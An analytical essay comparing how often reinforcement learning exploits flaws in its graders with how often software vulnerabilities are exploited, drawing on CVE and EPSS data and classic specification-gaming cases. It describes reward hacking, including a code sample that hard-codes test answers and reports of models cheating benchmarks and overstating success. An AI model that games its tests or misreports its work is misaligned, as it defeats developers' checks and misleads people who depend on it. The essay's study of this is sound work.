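# How often reinforcement learning exploits flaws in its training, compared with software vulnerabilities

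## The argument from unexploited flaws, and three ways to count exploitation

In reinforcement learning (RL), an AI model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes whatever scored well more likely the next time. The score is nearly always a stand-in for what the developers want. For example, passing a set of automatic tests stands in for working software. If the stand-in has a flaw, a model can score well without doing the task, and training will reward it for that. This is usually called reward hacking.

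Computer security has a much longer record of flaws and their exploitation than reinforcement learning does. Programs contain many mistakes that an attacker could use, called vulnerabilities, and the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists those that people have found and reported. Security researchers have evidence of real attacks on roughly one entry in a hundred, though estimates range from under 1% to about 6% depending on who counts and when.

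Experience with software suggests that most flaws in AI systems will go unexploited, while the better-known examples from RL suggest that training will find and exploit them. Deciding between these expectations requires looking carefully at what each field has counted, and out of what total.

### The argument from software

The argument runs like this:

1. Software is full of flaws.
2. Attackers exploit only a small share of them.
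3. An AI system's alignment (the match between what it pursues and what people want from it) will probably have small flaws too.
4. So any given small flaw in alignment is far from certain to be exploited, and a catastrophe that depends on such a flaw is far from certain as well.

The argument from unexploited flaws is an inference from security data against the claim that AI catastrophe is nearly certain. It has no canonical published statement, but its parts are easier to source. In *Vulnerability Abundance*, Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026) prove that the set of all software vulnerabilities is infinite. They wrote a 622-line program that starts with 11 vulnerabilities and adds a new module containing five more each time it runs, so after *k* runs it has 11 + 5*k*, with no upper limit. They don't claim that any ordinary program has infinitely many. They also put the share of catalogued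 vulnerabilities that attackers ever exploit below 6%.

The security analyst Dan Geer (2019) expresses the number of publicly known attacks as a product, *S* × *F* × *V* × *E* × *P*. *S* is the number of lines of code written, *F* is the fraction of lines that are wrong, *V* is the fraction of those errors that are vulnerabilities, *E* is the fraction of vulnerabilities that attackers turn into weapons, and *P* is the fraction of those weapons that the public learns about. The published exploitation rate is *E* × *P*, so if half of all exploitation stays hidden, the true rate is double the published one, which would still leave most flaws unused.

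Other writers have made looser versions of the point, about whether society copes with insecurity rather than whether a particular flaw gets exploited. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, recommends an essay in which Andrew Odlyzko argues that the world does remarkably well despite deficient security, and has avoided the giant digital catastrophes that people kept predicting. An online post, *What can we learn from insecure domains?*, challenges the idea that the world is fragile by listing systems that are very insecure but "basically work fine", including cryptocurrency, ordinary computer security, AI agents and nuclear weapons.

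The argument applies a rate measured for software flaws to AI flaws, for which there is no measured rate. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that alignment has no base-rate data, no system whose behaviour stays the same over time, and no workable list of the ways it can fail. The software figure therefore carries over only if the reasons most software flaws go unused also hold for AI. RL is the obvious place to check, since developers use it to train many AI models and it has flaws of its own.

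### Reinforcement learning through one coding task

Suppose developers want a model to get better at programming, so they ask it to write a function that turns any whole number from 1 to 3,999 into a Roman numeral. Three unit tests check the function. Each test runs it on one input (4, 9 or 1994) and compares the result with the right answer.

An environment is the task together with its files, tools and scoring. The grader is the part that assigns the reward, here the three tests. The policy is the model in training, so called because mathematically it is a rule that gives each possible output a probability.

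The policy answers the same task many times, with some randomness in each answer. One complete attempt is a rollout. Say there are eight. Two contain a correct converter, five contain bugs and fail at least one test, and the last contains this:

```
def roman(n):
    if n == 4: return "IV"
    if n == 9: return "IX"
    if n == 1994: return "MCMXCIV"
    return ""
```

The code passes all three tests, but it is right for only three of the 3,999 inputs and useless for the rest. Writing code that returns the expected answer only for the tested inputs is called test special-casing, and it is the standard reward hack in coding. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists hard-coded test answers among the ways current AI agents cheat.

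The grader gives a reward of 1 to each rollout that passes everything and 0 to the others. In one common method, the training program then subtracts the group's average reward, here 3/8 or 0.375, so the three passing rollouts score +0.625 and the five failing ones score −0.375. The program updates the policy by adjusting its internal numbers to make the text of the positive rollouts more likely and the text of the negative ones less likely, in proportion to those scores. The special-cased function is reinforced as much as the two genuine solutions because all three received the same reward.

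Training reinforces the hack more strongly when the task is too hard. If no honest attempt succeeds and the special-cased function is the only pass in eight, the average reward falls to 0.125 and the hack scores 0.875 above it. If none of the eight rollouts contains a hack, the gap in the tests has no effect on that update, because training strengthens only what the policy already produces occasionally.

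In this setting, a "flaw" or "loophole" is anything that makes a grader or environment reward something other than the intended work, whether or not a model exploits it.

### Why training might find what attackers leave alone

The reply to the argument from software is that RL is the closer comparison, and that flaws in a grader face a kind of pressure that flaws in a web server do not.

Attacking software costs money and effort. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos cite a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which the median time to build a working exploit was 22 days. Each exploit is custom work, fitted to one program's memory layout and defences. An attacker with limited time will choose flaws in widely used or valuable software and ignore the rest, and this goes a long way towards explaining why the rest stay unexploited. (The authors add that AI may change these costs quickly.)

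That reason to look elsewhere doesn't apply to an RL run, which tests the policy against the same grader repeatedly. The extra attempts use only computing time that the developers had planned to use anyway, and whatever the grader accepts becomes more common in the next batch. Nobody has to decide that the flaw is worth exploiting. Rogero calls it almost a tautology that successful cheating during training strengthens the tendency to cheat.

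The pressure to exploit a flaw depends on where the flaw is. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, considers a main AI system with a flawed helper system. The main system is more likely to exploit the helper when the helper supplies its training signal, and less likely to when it is optimising a goal unrelated to the helper. By that standard, flaws in the Roman numeral task's tests are about as exposed to exploitation as flaws can be. A flaw in a tool the policy happens to use is much less exposed if it doesn't affect the policy's score.

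The reply so far lacks a denominator. People write about training runs that went wrong in a funny or alarming way, and are less likely to write about a run in which a flaw in the grader sat unused for weeks. One commenter in an online discussion, *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI*, makes the same complaint about computer security, that people notice its failures and overlook its successes, even if the successes are far more numerous. A collection of hacks, however long, cannot show how often flaws lead to hacks. Somebody also has to count the flaws that went unexploited, or the runs in which no hack occurred.

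### Per flaw, per target, per attempt

Even with a denominator, "the exploitation rate" can mean at least three different fractions.

- The per-flaw rate is the share of existing flaws that anyone, or any training run, ever exploits.
- The per-target rate is the share of systems, environments or training runs that suffer at least one exploit.
- The per-attempt rate is the share of single attempts or rollouts that exploit a flaw.

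The three rates can differ widely. In an invented example, 50 environments have 20 flaws each, for a total of 1,000 flaws, and training produces 200 rollouts per environment, for a total of 10,000. In ten of the environments, the policy discovers one flaw and uses it in 50 of the 200 rollouts. It discovers none in the other 40 environments. The per-flaw rate is 10 out of 1,000 flaws, or 1%. The per-target rate is 10 out of 50 environments, or 20%. The per-attempt rate is 500 out of 10,000 rollouts, or 5%.

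All three correctly describe the same events. But someone who compared the 20% with the software figure of about 1% would conclude that training exploits flaws twenty times as readily as attackers do, when the per-flaw rates are equal. The mistake is easy to make because the software figure is per flaw, while the figures that circulate about AI models usually have a different denominator. Rogero's review includes three such figures, none of which gives the share of flaws that led to a hack. The evaluation group METR reported that the model Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one benchmark, a figure that includes failed hacks. The coding company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by a later Claude model on another benchmark, and judged that 63% of the *successful* solutions had retrieved a known answer. That figure leaves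 out every attempt that didn't succeed. The research group Transluce classed nearly 2% of a set of real coding sessions as severe cases of misbehaviour such as overstating success, so its figure concerns everyday use and covers more than hacked tests.

The per-flaw rate has its own weakness because it depends on how finely people count flaws. Under the catalogue's rules, the same type of mistake in two separate products gets two entries. After a thousand runs, the vulnerability-generating program will contain 5,011 vulnerabilities that nobody will attack. Adding them to the catalogue would lower the per-flaw rate without making any computer safer. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos expect the real rate to keep falling for a similar reason, as discovery outpaces exploitation. Flaws in graders are even harder to count. The three tests for Roman numerals could be counted as having one flaw (too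 few inputs) or 3,996 (one for each input they don't check), so the per-flaw rate for the same training run could be 100% or a small fraction of 1%.

Exploitation can also cause enormous harm when only a small share of flaws is exploited. If three or four software systems run on 90% of the world's machines, one working exploit for each puts 90% of machines at risk, even if nobody exploits thousands of other flaws. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos call this the small-exploit principle.

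The rate also depends on what counts as a hack. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, found that the term covers four distinct mechanisms. A policy can exploit a learned reward, such as the score given by a model that acts as judge. It can exploit the tests it can see, as the special-cased function does. It can tamper with the machinery that runs the task, for example by altering a timer. Or it can neglect qualities that nobody measures, such as whether the code is readable. Ulurmak and Kurban write that these "should not be pooled into one rate". Nearly every measured goal leaves something out, so a study that counted neglect as hacking could find it almost everywhere, while tampering with a timer takes a specific opening and the skill to use it. An average of the two would not show how often either happens. Test special-casing and tampering at least leave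 traces in the code or logs that an auditor can check.

### From one flaw to a whole system

The per-flaw and per-target rates are linked, and the link does a good deal of damage to the argument from software. Suppose each flaw has a probability *p* of being exploited, and that the flaws are independent, meaning that the fate of one tells you nothing about the fate of another. A single flaw escapes with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* flaws in a system escape with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of at least one exploit is whatever remains:

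1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Security teams routinely combine the risks of individual vulnerabilities. The industry body FIRST publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given vulnerability in the next 30 days. FIRST's *What is EPSS?* recommends combining these scores to estimate the chance of at least one exploitation across a server, a network or a whole company. Risk Based Prioritization's *Grouped EPSS* explains how to do this by calculating the chance that none of the vulnerabilities will be exploited and subtracting it from 1.

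With *p* at 1.3%, close to the software figure, the results are:

| Flaws in the system | Expected number exploited | Chance of at least one exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 0.13 | 12% |
| 53 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.3 | 73% |
| 500 | 6.5 | 99.9% |

So a system will almost certainly suffer an exploit if it has enough flaws, even when each one is unlikely to be exploited. To keep a system with 500 flaws below a 1% chance of any exploit, the per-flaw probability would have to be about one in 50,000. The argument from software is strong if an AI system's alignment has one small flaw, but very weak if it has hundreds and any one of them would be enough to break it. A commenter in the security-mindset discussion similarly points out that optimistic assumptions about AI don't have to fail in every case, only in one set of circumstances that somebody brings about. The formula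 also counts the many exploits that do little harm.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) makes a similar argument about attempts. Even a tiny failure rate produces many failures once people use a system millions of times. At one failure per million uses, ten million uses produce ten failures on average. Großmann accepts that this is tolerable in many applications, but worries about those where a single failure can spread, for example through systems that copy themselves.

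The 73% and 99.9% figures depend heavily on the assumption that flaws are exploited independently, and real flaws are not. The US standards agency NIST published a metric for past exploitation, which Mell and Spring (2025) proposed in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*. Infosecurity Europe's *Vulnerability Management* lists the assumption of independent events as one of the metric's limitations. The error can be large. Suppose capable attackers target only one system in ten, and each flaw in those systems has a 13% chance of exploitation, while flaws in the other systems have none. The average per-flaw rate is still 1.3%. But with 100 flaws per system, the attackers get into practically every system they target and no others, so a system picked at random has about a 10% chance of being exploited, compared with 73% from the formula.

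Dependence between flaws can also raise the chance that at least one is exploited. An attacker who needs only one way in may stop after finding it, which makes exploits of the other flaws less likely. If 50 flaws each have a 1.3% chance of being exploited and no two are ever exploited in the same system, the chance of at least one exploit is 50 × 1.3%, or 65%, compared with 48% under independence. Separate targets can also fail together, because organisations that run the same popular component share its flaws, and one new exploit reaches all of them at once.

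In RL the same formula applies to rollouts, with the number of attempts in place of the number of flaws. If the policy special-cases the tests once in 10,000 rollouts, and a training run contains 50,000, the chance of at least one special-cased solution is 99.3%. If it does so once in ten million, the chance is 0.5%. But RL's updates make the attempts dependent on one another. Once the grader has rewarded a hack, the update makes the next one slightly more likely, which makes another reward more likely, so a rate that began at one in 10,000 may rise well above that. The same gap in the tests can therefore be almost certain to affect one training run and very unlikely to affect another, depending on how often the policy tried the exploit before any reward for it.

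## Software vulnerabilities: about one in a hundred is known to be exploited

The software figure is a per-flaw rate, the share of all CVE entries with known evidence of a real attack. Both the number of exploited entries and the total depend on who keeps the list and what they accept.

### What goes into the figure

A typical entry, CVE-2026-1731, describes a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that lets an attacker run commands on the machine without logging in. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset built on the catalogue, explains that an authorised numbering body, usually the product's maker or an outside research organisation, issues each entry. An entry records that a flaw exists, but not whether anyone has written an attack for it or whether an attack would be worth the effort.

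Security researchers call a flaw "exploited in the wild" when someone has used it against real systems, though they differ on whether a failed attempt is enough. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the best-known list of such flaws, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), and federal agencies must fix the listed flaws by a deadline. In Help Net Security's *200 new CVEs a day and no realistic way to patch them all* (2026), Ryan Dewhurst calls the catalogue authoritative but incomplete, and biased towards federal agencies. Dewhurst runs KEVIntel, a company that looks for exploited flaws CISA hasn't listed yet.

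The security company VulnCheck keeps a longer list of the same kind. It gathers reports from dozens of other organisations and runs "canaries", real, vulnerable machines that it puts online to see who attacks them.

EPSS, the forecasting model that FIRST publishes, is trained on attack attempts detected by intrusion-detection systems on company networks and by honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to attract attacks. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) introduced a model that estimated the chance of exploitation within twelve months of disclosure. Later versions switched to the 30-day window, which fits many companies' monthly patching cycle.

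### The latest counts

VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that this was 1.4% of the CVEs published in the same six months. Epoch AI's monthly totals for the period add up to 34,903 CVEs, which also gives 1.4%.

The 1.4% isn't the share of those 34,903 flaws that attackers exploited, because 148 of the 495, or 30%, belong with earlier years' entries. The first evidence that those 148 were exploited came more than a year after publication. The ratio is a rough guide while both numbers are steady, but when new entries suddenly double, it drops even if each flaw's eventual chance of exploitation hasn't changed.

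CIO Dive's figure of just under 1% for 2025 leaves out flaws with identifiers from earlier years. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities that year, and 47.7% of them, about 420, had 2025 identifiers. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, counts 48,150 CVEs for 2025, so the share is 0.9%. This share understates how many will eventually be exploited, because attackers had only days to exploit a flaw published in December.

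Following a fixed group of flaws for years gives a cleaner measure. Root Evidence (2026), a security startup, did this for every CVE published from 2018 to July 2026 and found that 1.48% had confirmed exploitation. The share was below 2.2% for each complete year of publication, including the early years, whose flaws attackers have had plenty of time to exploit.

Google's threat researchers saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, or one in 431, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Their data end in August, so most of those flaws were only a few months old.

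### Why other researchers get about 6%

The people who build EPSS report a rate about four times Root Evidence's. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) reports exploitation activity against 6.4% of all CVEs published by the end of 2022. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (2024) gives a share of 5.8%.

| Source | What it counted | Exploited | Out of | Share |
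|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 2025 flaws exploited in 2025 | about 420 | 48,150 | 0.9% |
| VulnCheck | additions to its list, against new CVEs, January to June 2026 | 495 | 34,903 | 1.4% |
| Root Evidence | CVEs from 2018 to July 2026 with confirmed exploitation | 3,769 | 253,912 | 1.48% |
| Cyentia Institute | all CVEs to May 2024 with any recorded attempt | 13,807 | 237,687 | 5.8% |
| Jacobs and colleagues | all CVEs to December 2022 with any recorded attempt | 12,243 | 192,035 | 6.4% |

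Time explains some of the gap between VulnCheck's figures and the EPSS ones, since a flaw that nobody attacks in its first year may be attacked in its fifth. But time can't explain most of the gap, because Root Evidence followed some flaws for eight years and its figure was still near 1.5%.

The standard of evidence probably matters more. In their 2023 paper, Jacobs and colleagues count any recorded attempt, whether or not it succeeded or the target had the flaw. For example, they count a bot firing a WordPress exploit at a decoy server that doesn't run WordPress. They also can't separate criminals from researchers who probe the internet for legitimate reasons, though they doubt that researchers account for much of the activity. Their data partners run hundreds of thousands of sensors, which pick up attempts that never lead to a public report. So the 6% is roughly the share of flaws that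 someone has been seen trying to exploit, while the 1.5% is the share with a confirmed attack.

A newer figure from the EPSS developers fits neither. Empirical Security (2026) writes that about one in 40 published vulnerabilities, or 2.5%, is ever exploited. That figure may instead be the share attacked during a test period. The company says random guessing would score 0.025 in its test of the model, and on the accuracy measure used for earlier versions of EPSS, the score for random guessing equals the share of vulnerabilities attacked during the test period.

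### Errors in both directions

No one has a complete record of exploitation. The EPSS sensors mostly detect attacks that already have a signature, so they miss new methods. They also sit mainly at the public edge of company networks, where they are poorly placed to detect attacks on medical devices, cars or factory equipment. Software makers sometimes hide attacks too. Dewhurst describes companies that deny any exploitation while publishing technical traces that could only have come from a real incident.

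Lists of exploited vulnerabilities differ enough to show that each misses many. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck listed 495, while Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) gives 239 for Flashpoint's list and 82 for CISA's. VulnCheck's own canaries detected attacks on 61 of its 495, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

Comparing two lists of exploited flaws also gives a rough idea of how many both miss. Cyentia Institute found that EPSS sources had recorded activity for 705 of the 1,117 flaws then on CISA's list, or 63%. If those sources caught the same 63% of all exploited flaws, the true number would be about 21,900 rather than 13,807, and the share of flaws exploited would rise from 5.8% to about 9%. This is only a guess, because the flaws on CISA's list aren't a random sample of exploited flaws.

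The measured rate is also too low because the catalogue includes some flaws that attackers could never have used. Epoch AI notes that the Linux project gained the right to issue its own entries in February 2024 and then issued them for thousands of routine bug fixes. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) adds that GitHub and VulnCheck have been filling in old records, which inflates the totals. But even if half the catalogue's entries were useless, removing them would only double the rate, from 1.4% to 2.8%.

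Other errors make the measured rate too high. The EPSS data, at least, counts failed attempts as exploitation. A bigger error is that the catalogue leaves out a huge number of flaws that nobody exploits. Google's researchers say that cloud companies often fix AI-found flaws in their own systems without requesting a CVE. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with AI, but by July VulnCheck could trace only 126 of them to published CVEs. Many of the rest may be duplicates or mistakes. Any real ones belong in the denominator, along with all the flaws that nobody has found yet.

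Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation data, deliberately doesn't divide the number of exploited flaws by the number published. Its stated reason is that more organisations can now issue CVEs, which increases the published count but not the exploited count. VulnCheck's data suggest that the exploited count increases too. It rose sharply from 2024, around the time that three WordPress security firms began issuing many more CVEs for plugins. A flaw without a CVE identifier doesn't appear in either count, even if attackers are using it.

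It seems safest to give the share of vulnerabilities exploited as a range, from about 1% if only confirmed attacks count to perhaps 10% if any attempt counts. None of these corrections brings the share close to half.

### Why attackers leave most flaws alone

Attack records show that attackers favour flaws that are more useful to them or easier to exploit. In December 2022, Jacobs and colleagues' sensors recorded attempts to exploit almost 8,000 flaws, about 4% of the catalogue. Flaws that let an attacker run code on the target made up 17% of the catalogue but 48% of those under attack. Flaws that need no login made up 70% of the catalogue and 88% of those under attack.

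Ready-made tools made the biggest difference. Metasploit is a free toolkit of working exploits, and attackers targeted 60.5% of the flaws with a Metasploit module that month. The people who write modules pick flaws that are worth attacking, so the reduced effort can't explain all of the rise from 4% to 60%. Still, the per-flaw rate can be very high when a flaw is valuable and takes almost no effort to try.

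Even when exploit code is easy to get, attackers need something to gain from using it. VulnCheck tracked exploits for 10,480 of the flaws with 2025 identifiers, about 25 times as many as attackers are known to have used that year. A lot of this code came from AI models, and CIO Dive reports that much of it didn't work. Still, attackers seem to have ignored a good deal of working code.

Attackers also don't need many flaws. If an old exploit still works, they have little reason to develop a new one. The Cyentia Institute analysed 8.6 million daily observations of exploitation and found that 38% targeted flaws that had been public for more than ten years. Only about 5% targeted flaws less than a year old.

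Patching prevents some exploitation, but companies patch too slowly for this to explain the low rate. Tenable (2026), summarising Verizon's yearly report on data breaches, gives a median time to patch of 43 days, up from 32. An earlier study cited by Jacobs and colleagues found that the typical company fixed only 15.5% of its open vulnerabilities in a month. Most flaws therefore stay open for weeks on at least some machines, and attackers still don't exploit them. More flaws probably escape exploitation because attackers have no interest in them than because companies fix them quickly.

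Many flaws are also in products that few people run or that attackers can't reach over the internet. Exploited flaws are concentrated in public-facing software. Systems for managing website content, such as WordPress and its plugins, accounted for a third of VulnCheck's additions in the first half of 2026.

Most exploited flaws affect very few organisations. In Cyentia Institute data from more than 100,000 organisations, half of all exploited flaws never appeared at more than 0.02% of them. Only 4.5% of exploited flaws reached more than a tenth of organisations, which is about 620 flaws, or one in 380 of the whole catalogue. "Exploited in the wild" can therefore mean anything from a handful of attempts to a worldwide campaign, and the usual counts give both the same weight.

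### The same attacks, counted by product

The low rate per flaw doesn't mean that most products escape attack. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) describes one example, the XWEB EVO, a controller that supermarkets use to run their refrigeration. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in it, and attackers have exploited two. The first attempt came an hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the US government's vulnerability database. One of the 14 is enough by itself to give an attacker full control of the device, with a single request and no password.

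For large makers of network edge devices, such as firewalls and routers, at least one exploited flaw a year is also close to normal. VulnCheck reports that the "large majority" of manufacturers of these devices continue to have newly exploited flaws. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 22 additions to CISA's list for Cisco by 27 November 2026, up from 7 in 2025. These companies each have many products, in one of the categories attackers favor most, so their figures don't represent software in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) reports that VulnCheck's 884 exploited flaws for 2025 were spread over hundreds of vendors and products, with 191 of them in edge devices.

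### AI-driven discovery in 2026

In 2026 AI tools began to find software flaws on an unexpected scale. New CVEs rose from 4,275 in January to 17,223 in November, according to Epoch AI's data. In June FIRST expected about 66,000 for the whole year, but by VulnCheck's count the total passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. No single programme dominates the surge. Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 of the year's CVEs, about 0.5%, and that many other researchers and companies found the rest.

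The share of vulnerabilities known to be exploited didn't rise as more were discovered. In November VulnCheck still put it at around 1.4%, Clubic reports. But because the total was much larger, many more flaws were exploited. VulnCheck had added 1,363 to its list by then, compared with 884 in all of 2025. It added 495 in the first half of the year and the other 868 in the next four and a half months or so, at more than twice the earlier monthly pace. CISA's much shorter list showed no rise in exploited flaws as of July, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026), but by 27 November KBY Technologies counted 324 additions to it, compared with 224 in 2025.

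The ratio has been steady only recently. VulnCheck's figure fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, because new CVEs grew faster than exploitation did. Exploitation roughly kept up in the autumn, when the most new CVEs appeared, which would not be expected if attackers could handle only a fixed number of flaws. AI may be part of the reason. Google's researchers suggest that attackers now use language models to study patches and turn them into working exploits. The median time from publication to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

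VulnCheck also combined two lists of flaws whose discovery was credited to AI and found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%, close to the overall rate of 1.4%. It concluded that the data don't show that AI-found flaws are inherently more likely to be exploited.

That comparison isn't quite fair, because the 1.4% includes attacks on flaws that had been public for years, while most of the 1,061 AI-found flaws are probably recent, since AI-assisted discovery is so new. Among all CVEs published in the first half of 2026, attackers exploited roughly 200 within 31 days, or about 0.6%. AI-found flaws may therefore be exploited somewhat more often than others of the same age. Fourteen cases are too few to be sure, since they are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

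Flaws discovered by AI could plausibly be exploited either more or less often than others. Developers often point AI tools at important software, and Google's researchers found that half of the flaws probably discovered by AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. An AI research agent called Hacktron discovered the BeyondTrust flaw, which let attackers run code remotely, and they were using it within four days of its disclosure. But the people running the tools are often the software's own makers, who can fix a flaw before anyone else hears of it. Google itself reported 401 of the 433 flaws it fixed in one July update to Chrome.

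## Simulators and games: many recorded exploits, few counts of failures

Researchers collected many of the early examples of reward hacking in simulators and video games. These environments have no equivalent of the CVE catalogue, so there is no total number of flaws from which to calculate a rate. The evidence is mostly anecdotal.

The best-known exploits in simulators and games date from 1994 to 2019 and involve small neural networks or evolved programs that learned by trial and error in a single simulator. Developers now train large language models that can read a task's code and reason about its grader, so the older cases are a poor guide to how often models exploit flaws in current training. They still make it easy to see how such exploits arise, and a few of the papers also indicate how many runs missed the flaw.

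### Exploits found by trial and error

In the video game CoastRunners, the aim is to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent the company trained on that score. The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappear after each hit and circled there, timing its turns to hit them as they came back. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

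The failure came from assuming that a high score meant a good race, not from a bug in the game. OpenAI doesn't say how many runs ended in the lagoon, or whether agents did anything similar in the other racing games it used for testing. It says that imperfect scores like this one often work well.

Other exploits depend on real bugs. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve designs on computers. Typically, a program makes many random variations of a design, scores each one with a formula, and copies the best with further random changes. Like RL, this method repeatedly tries things and keeps whatever scores well, though it isn't RL in the strict sense.

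In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and selected the best swimmers. The simulator approximated movement in small time steps, which worked well at ordinary speeds but let errors add up at high speeds. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated error drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Others, selected for jumping, knocked the corners of two body parts together in a way that triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air. After Sims fixed the bugs, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

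Fixing one flaw doesn't always stop a search from exploiting another. William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point in space. After the physicists corrected their model, the next search broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

Some simulator bugs are very easy to trigger. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve control software for the brakes that bring aircraft to a stop when they land on a carrier. The software scored better if it kept the forces on the aircraft low. He expected this to take many generations, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. The evolved programs were creating forces too large for the simulator to store, so the number rolled over and the simulator recorded zero force.

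### How many runs found the bug

The closest thing to a proper count comes from the arcade game Q\*bert. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks to play it with an evolution strategy. In each round, the strategy makes 798 slightly different copies of a network, has each one play a game, and combines the best 50 into the next network. One network learned to complete the first level and then jump between platforms, apparently at random. For some reason the game didn't move on to the second level, and the platforms blinked while the score climbed to almost a million. Lehman and colleagues put the previous record at around 24,000 and report that the game's original developers hadn't known about the bug, although they had worked on a different version.

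Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared two evolution strategies and trained each one three times per game. They don't state how many of the six Q\*bert runs found the bug, but judging by the scores, probably only one did. Its final network averaged about 263,000 points over 30 test games, while the other five averaged less than 17,000. Even the network that found the bug scored low in 22 of its 30 games, so it triggered the bug about a quarter of the time.

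The same methods also missed things that any human player would notice. In Seaquest, a submarine game, most runs produced a strategy of diving to the bottom and shooting left and right until the oxygen ran out.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment gives a count across training set-ups. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams against each other in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned reward when no seeker could see them, and seekers earned it when they could see at least one hider. The hiders learned to build forts out of boxes, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected no further strategies after that.

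After about 380 million games, however, the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and "surf" it to the fort. The simulator let agents push themselves forward even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent that stood on a box and gripped it moved the box with it. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built a fort.

Baker and colleagues repeated the training in seven settings, which differed in the number of agents, the boxes, the starting positions and the presence of walls. Box surfing appeared in only three. In three of the other four, the hiders never learned to lock the ramps away, so the seekers didn't need another way in. In the seventh, the hiders did lock the ramps, but the seekers still didn't learn to surf.

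The same kind of search can exploit one physics flaw almost immediately but take hundreds of millions of games to exploit another, or never exploit it. A program that controls brakes will produce a huge force by accident sooner or later. Box surfing takes longer to discover because an agent must bring a box to a ramp, climb up, grip the box and push, and the earlier steps earn no reward by themselves.

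### Why the collected examples don't give a rate

Victoria Krakovna and other researchers at DeepMind keep the best-known list of such cases. They call the behaviour specification gaming, which is roughly the same thing as reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reports about 60 examples, taken from earlier lists and other researchers' contributions.

A copy of the list's spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has columns for a description, a video, the authors and the sources, but none for the number of runs or for attempts that failed. Some entries come from papers and others from YouTube videos or social media. For example, one person rewarded a Roomba vacuum cleaner for speed and penalised it for hitting things with its bumper, and it learned to drive backwards because it has no bumpers on the back. The hide-and-seek entry is unusual in giving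 any hint of frequency. It quotes OpenAI as saying that when nothing penalised hiders for leaving the play area, they learned to run away endlessly with a box only "in rare cases".

A list of sixty examples could have come from 100 flawed training set-ups, a rate of 60%, or from 6,000, a rate of 1%. The list doesn't show which, because nobody submits simulators whose bugs weren't exploited.

Lehman and colleagues selected their cases similarly. They requested anecdotes through mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published what they call a "greatest hits" collection. They suggest that a survey of researchers could measure how often surprises happen.

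The record also leaves out many exploits. Researchers usually treat an exploit as a nuisance, fix the bug and rerun the experiment. Lehman and colleagues point out that papers then report the final successful experiment as if it were the only one. Nobody can correct for the missing cases by guessing, because nobody can count unused bugs without knowing about them, and people had played Q\*bert for decades without reporting that bug.

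Theory doesn't provide a failure rate either. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) examines when a stand-in reward is "unhackable", meaning that no change in behaviour can raise the stand-in reward while lowering the true one. If a policy can choose its actions with any probabilities, a stand-in reward is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant, and so gives no guidance. Nearly every stand-in reward therefore has a flaw in this sense, including those that cause no trouble in practice, but this result doesn't show whether training will find the flaw.

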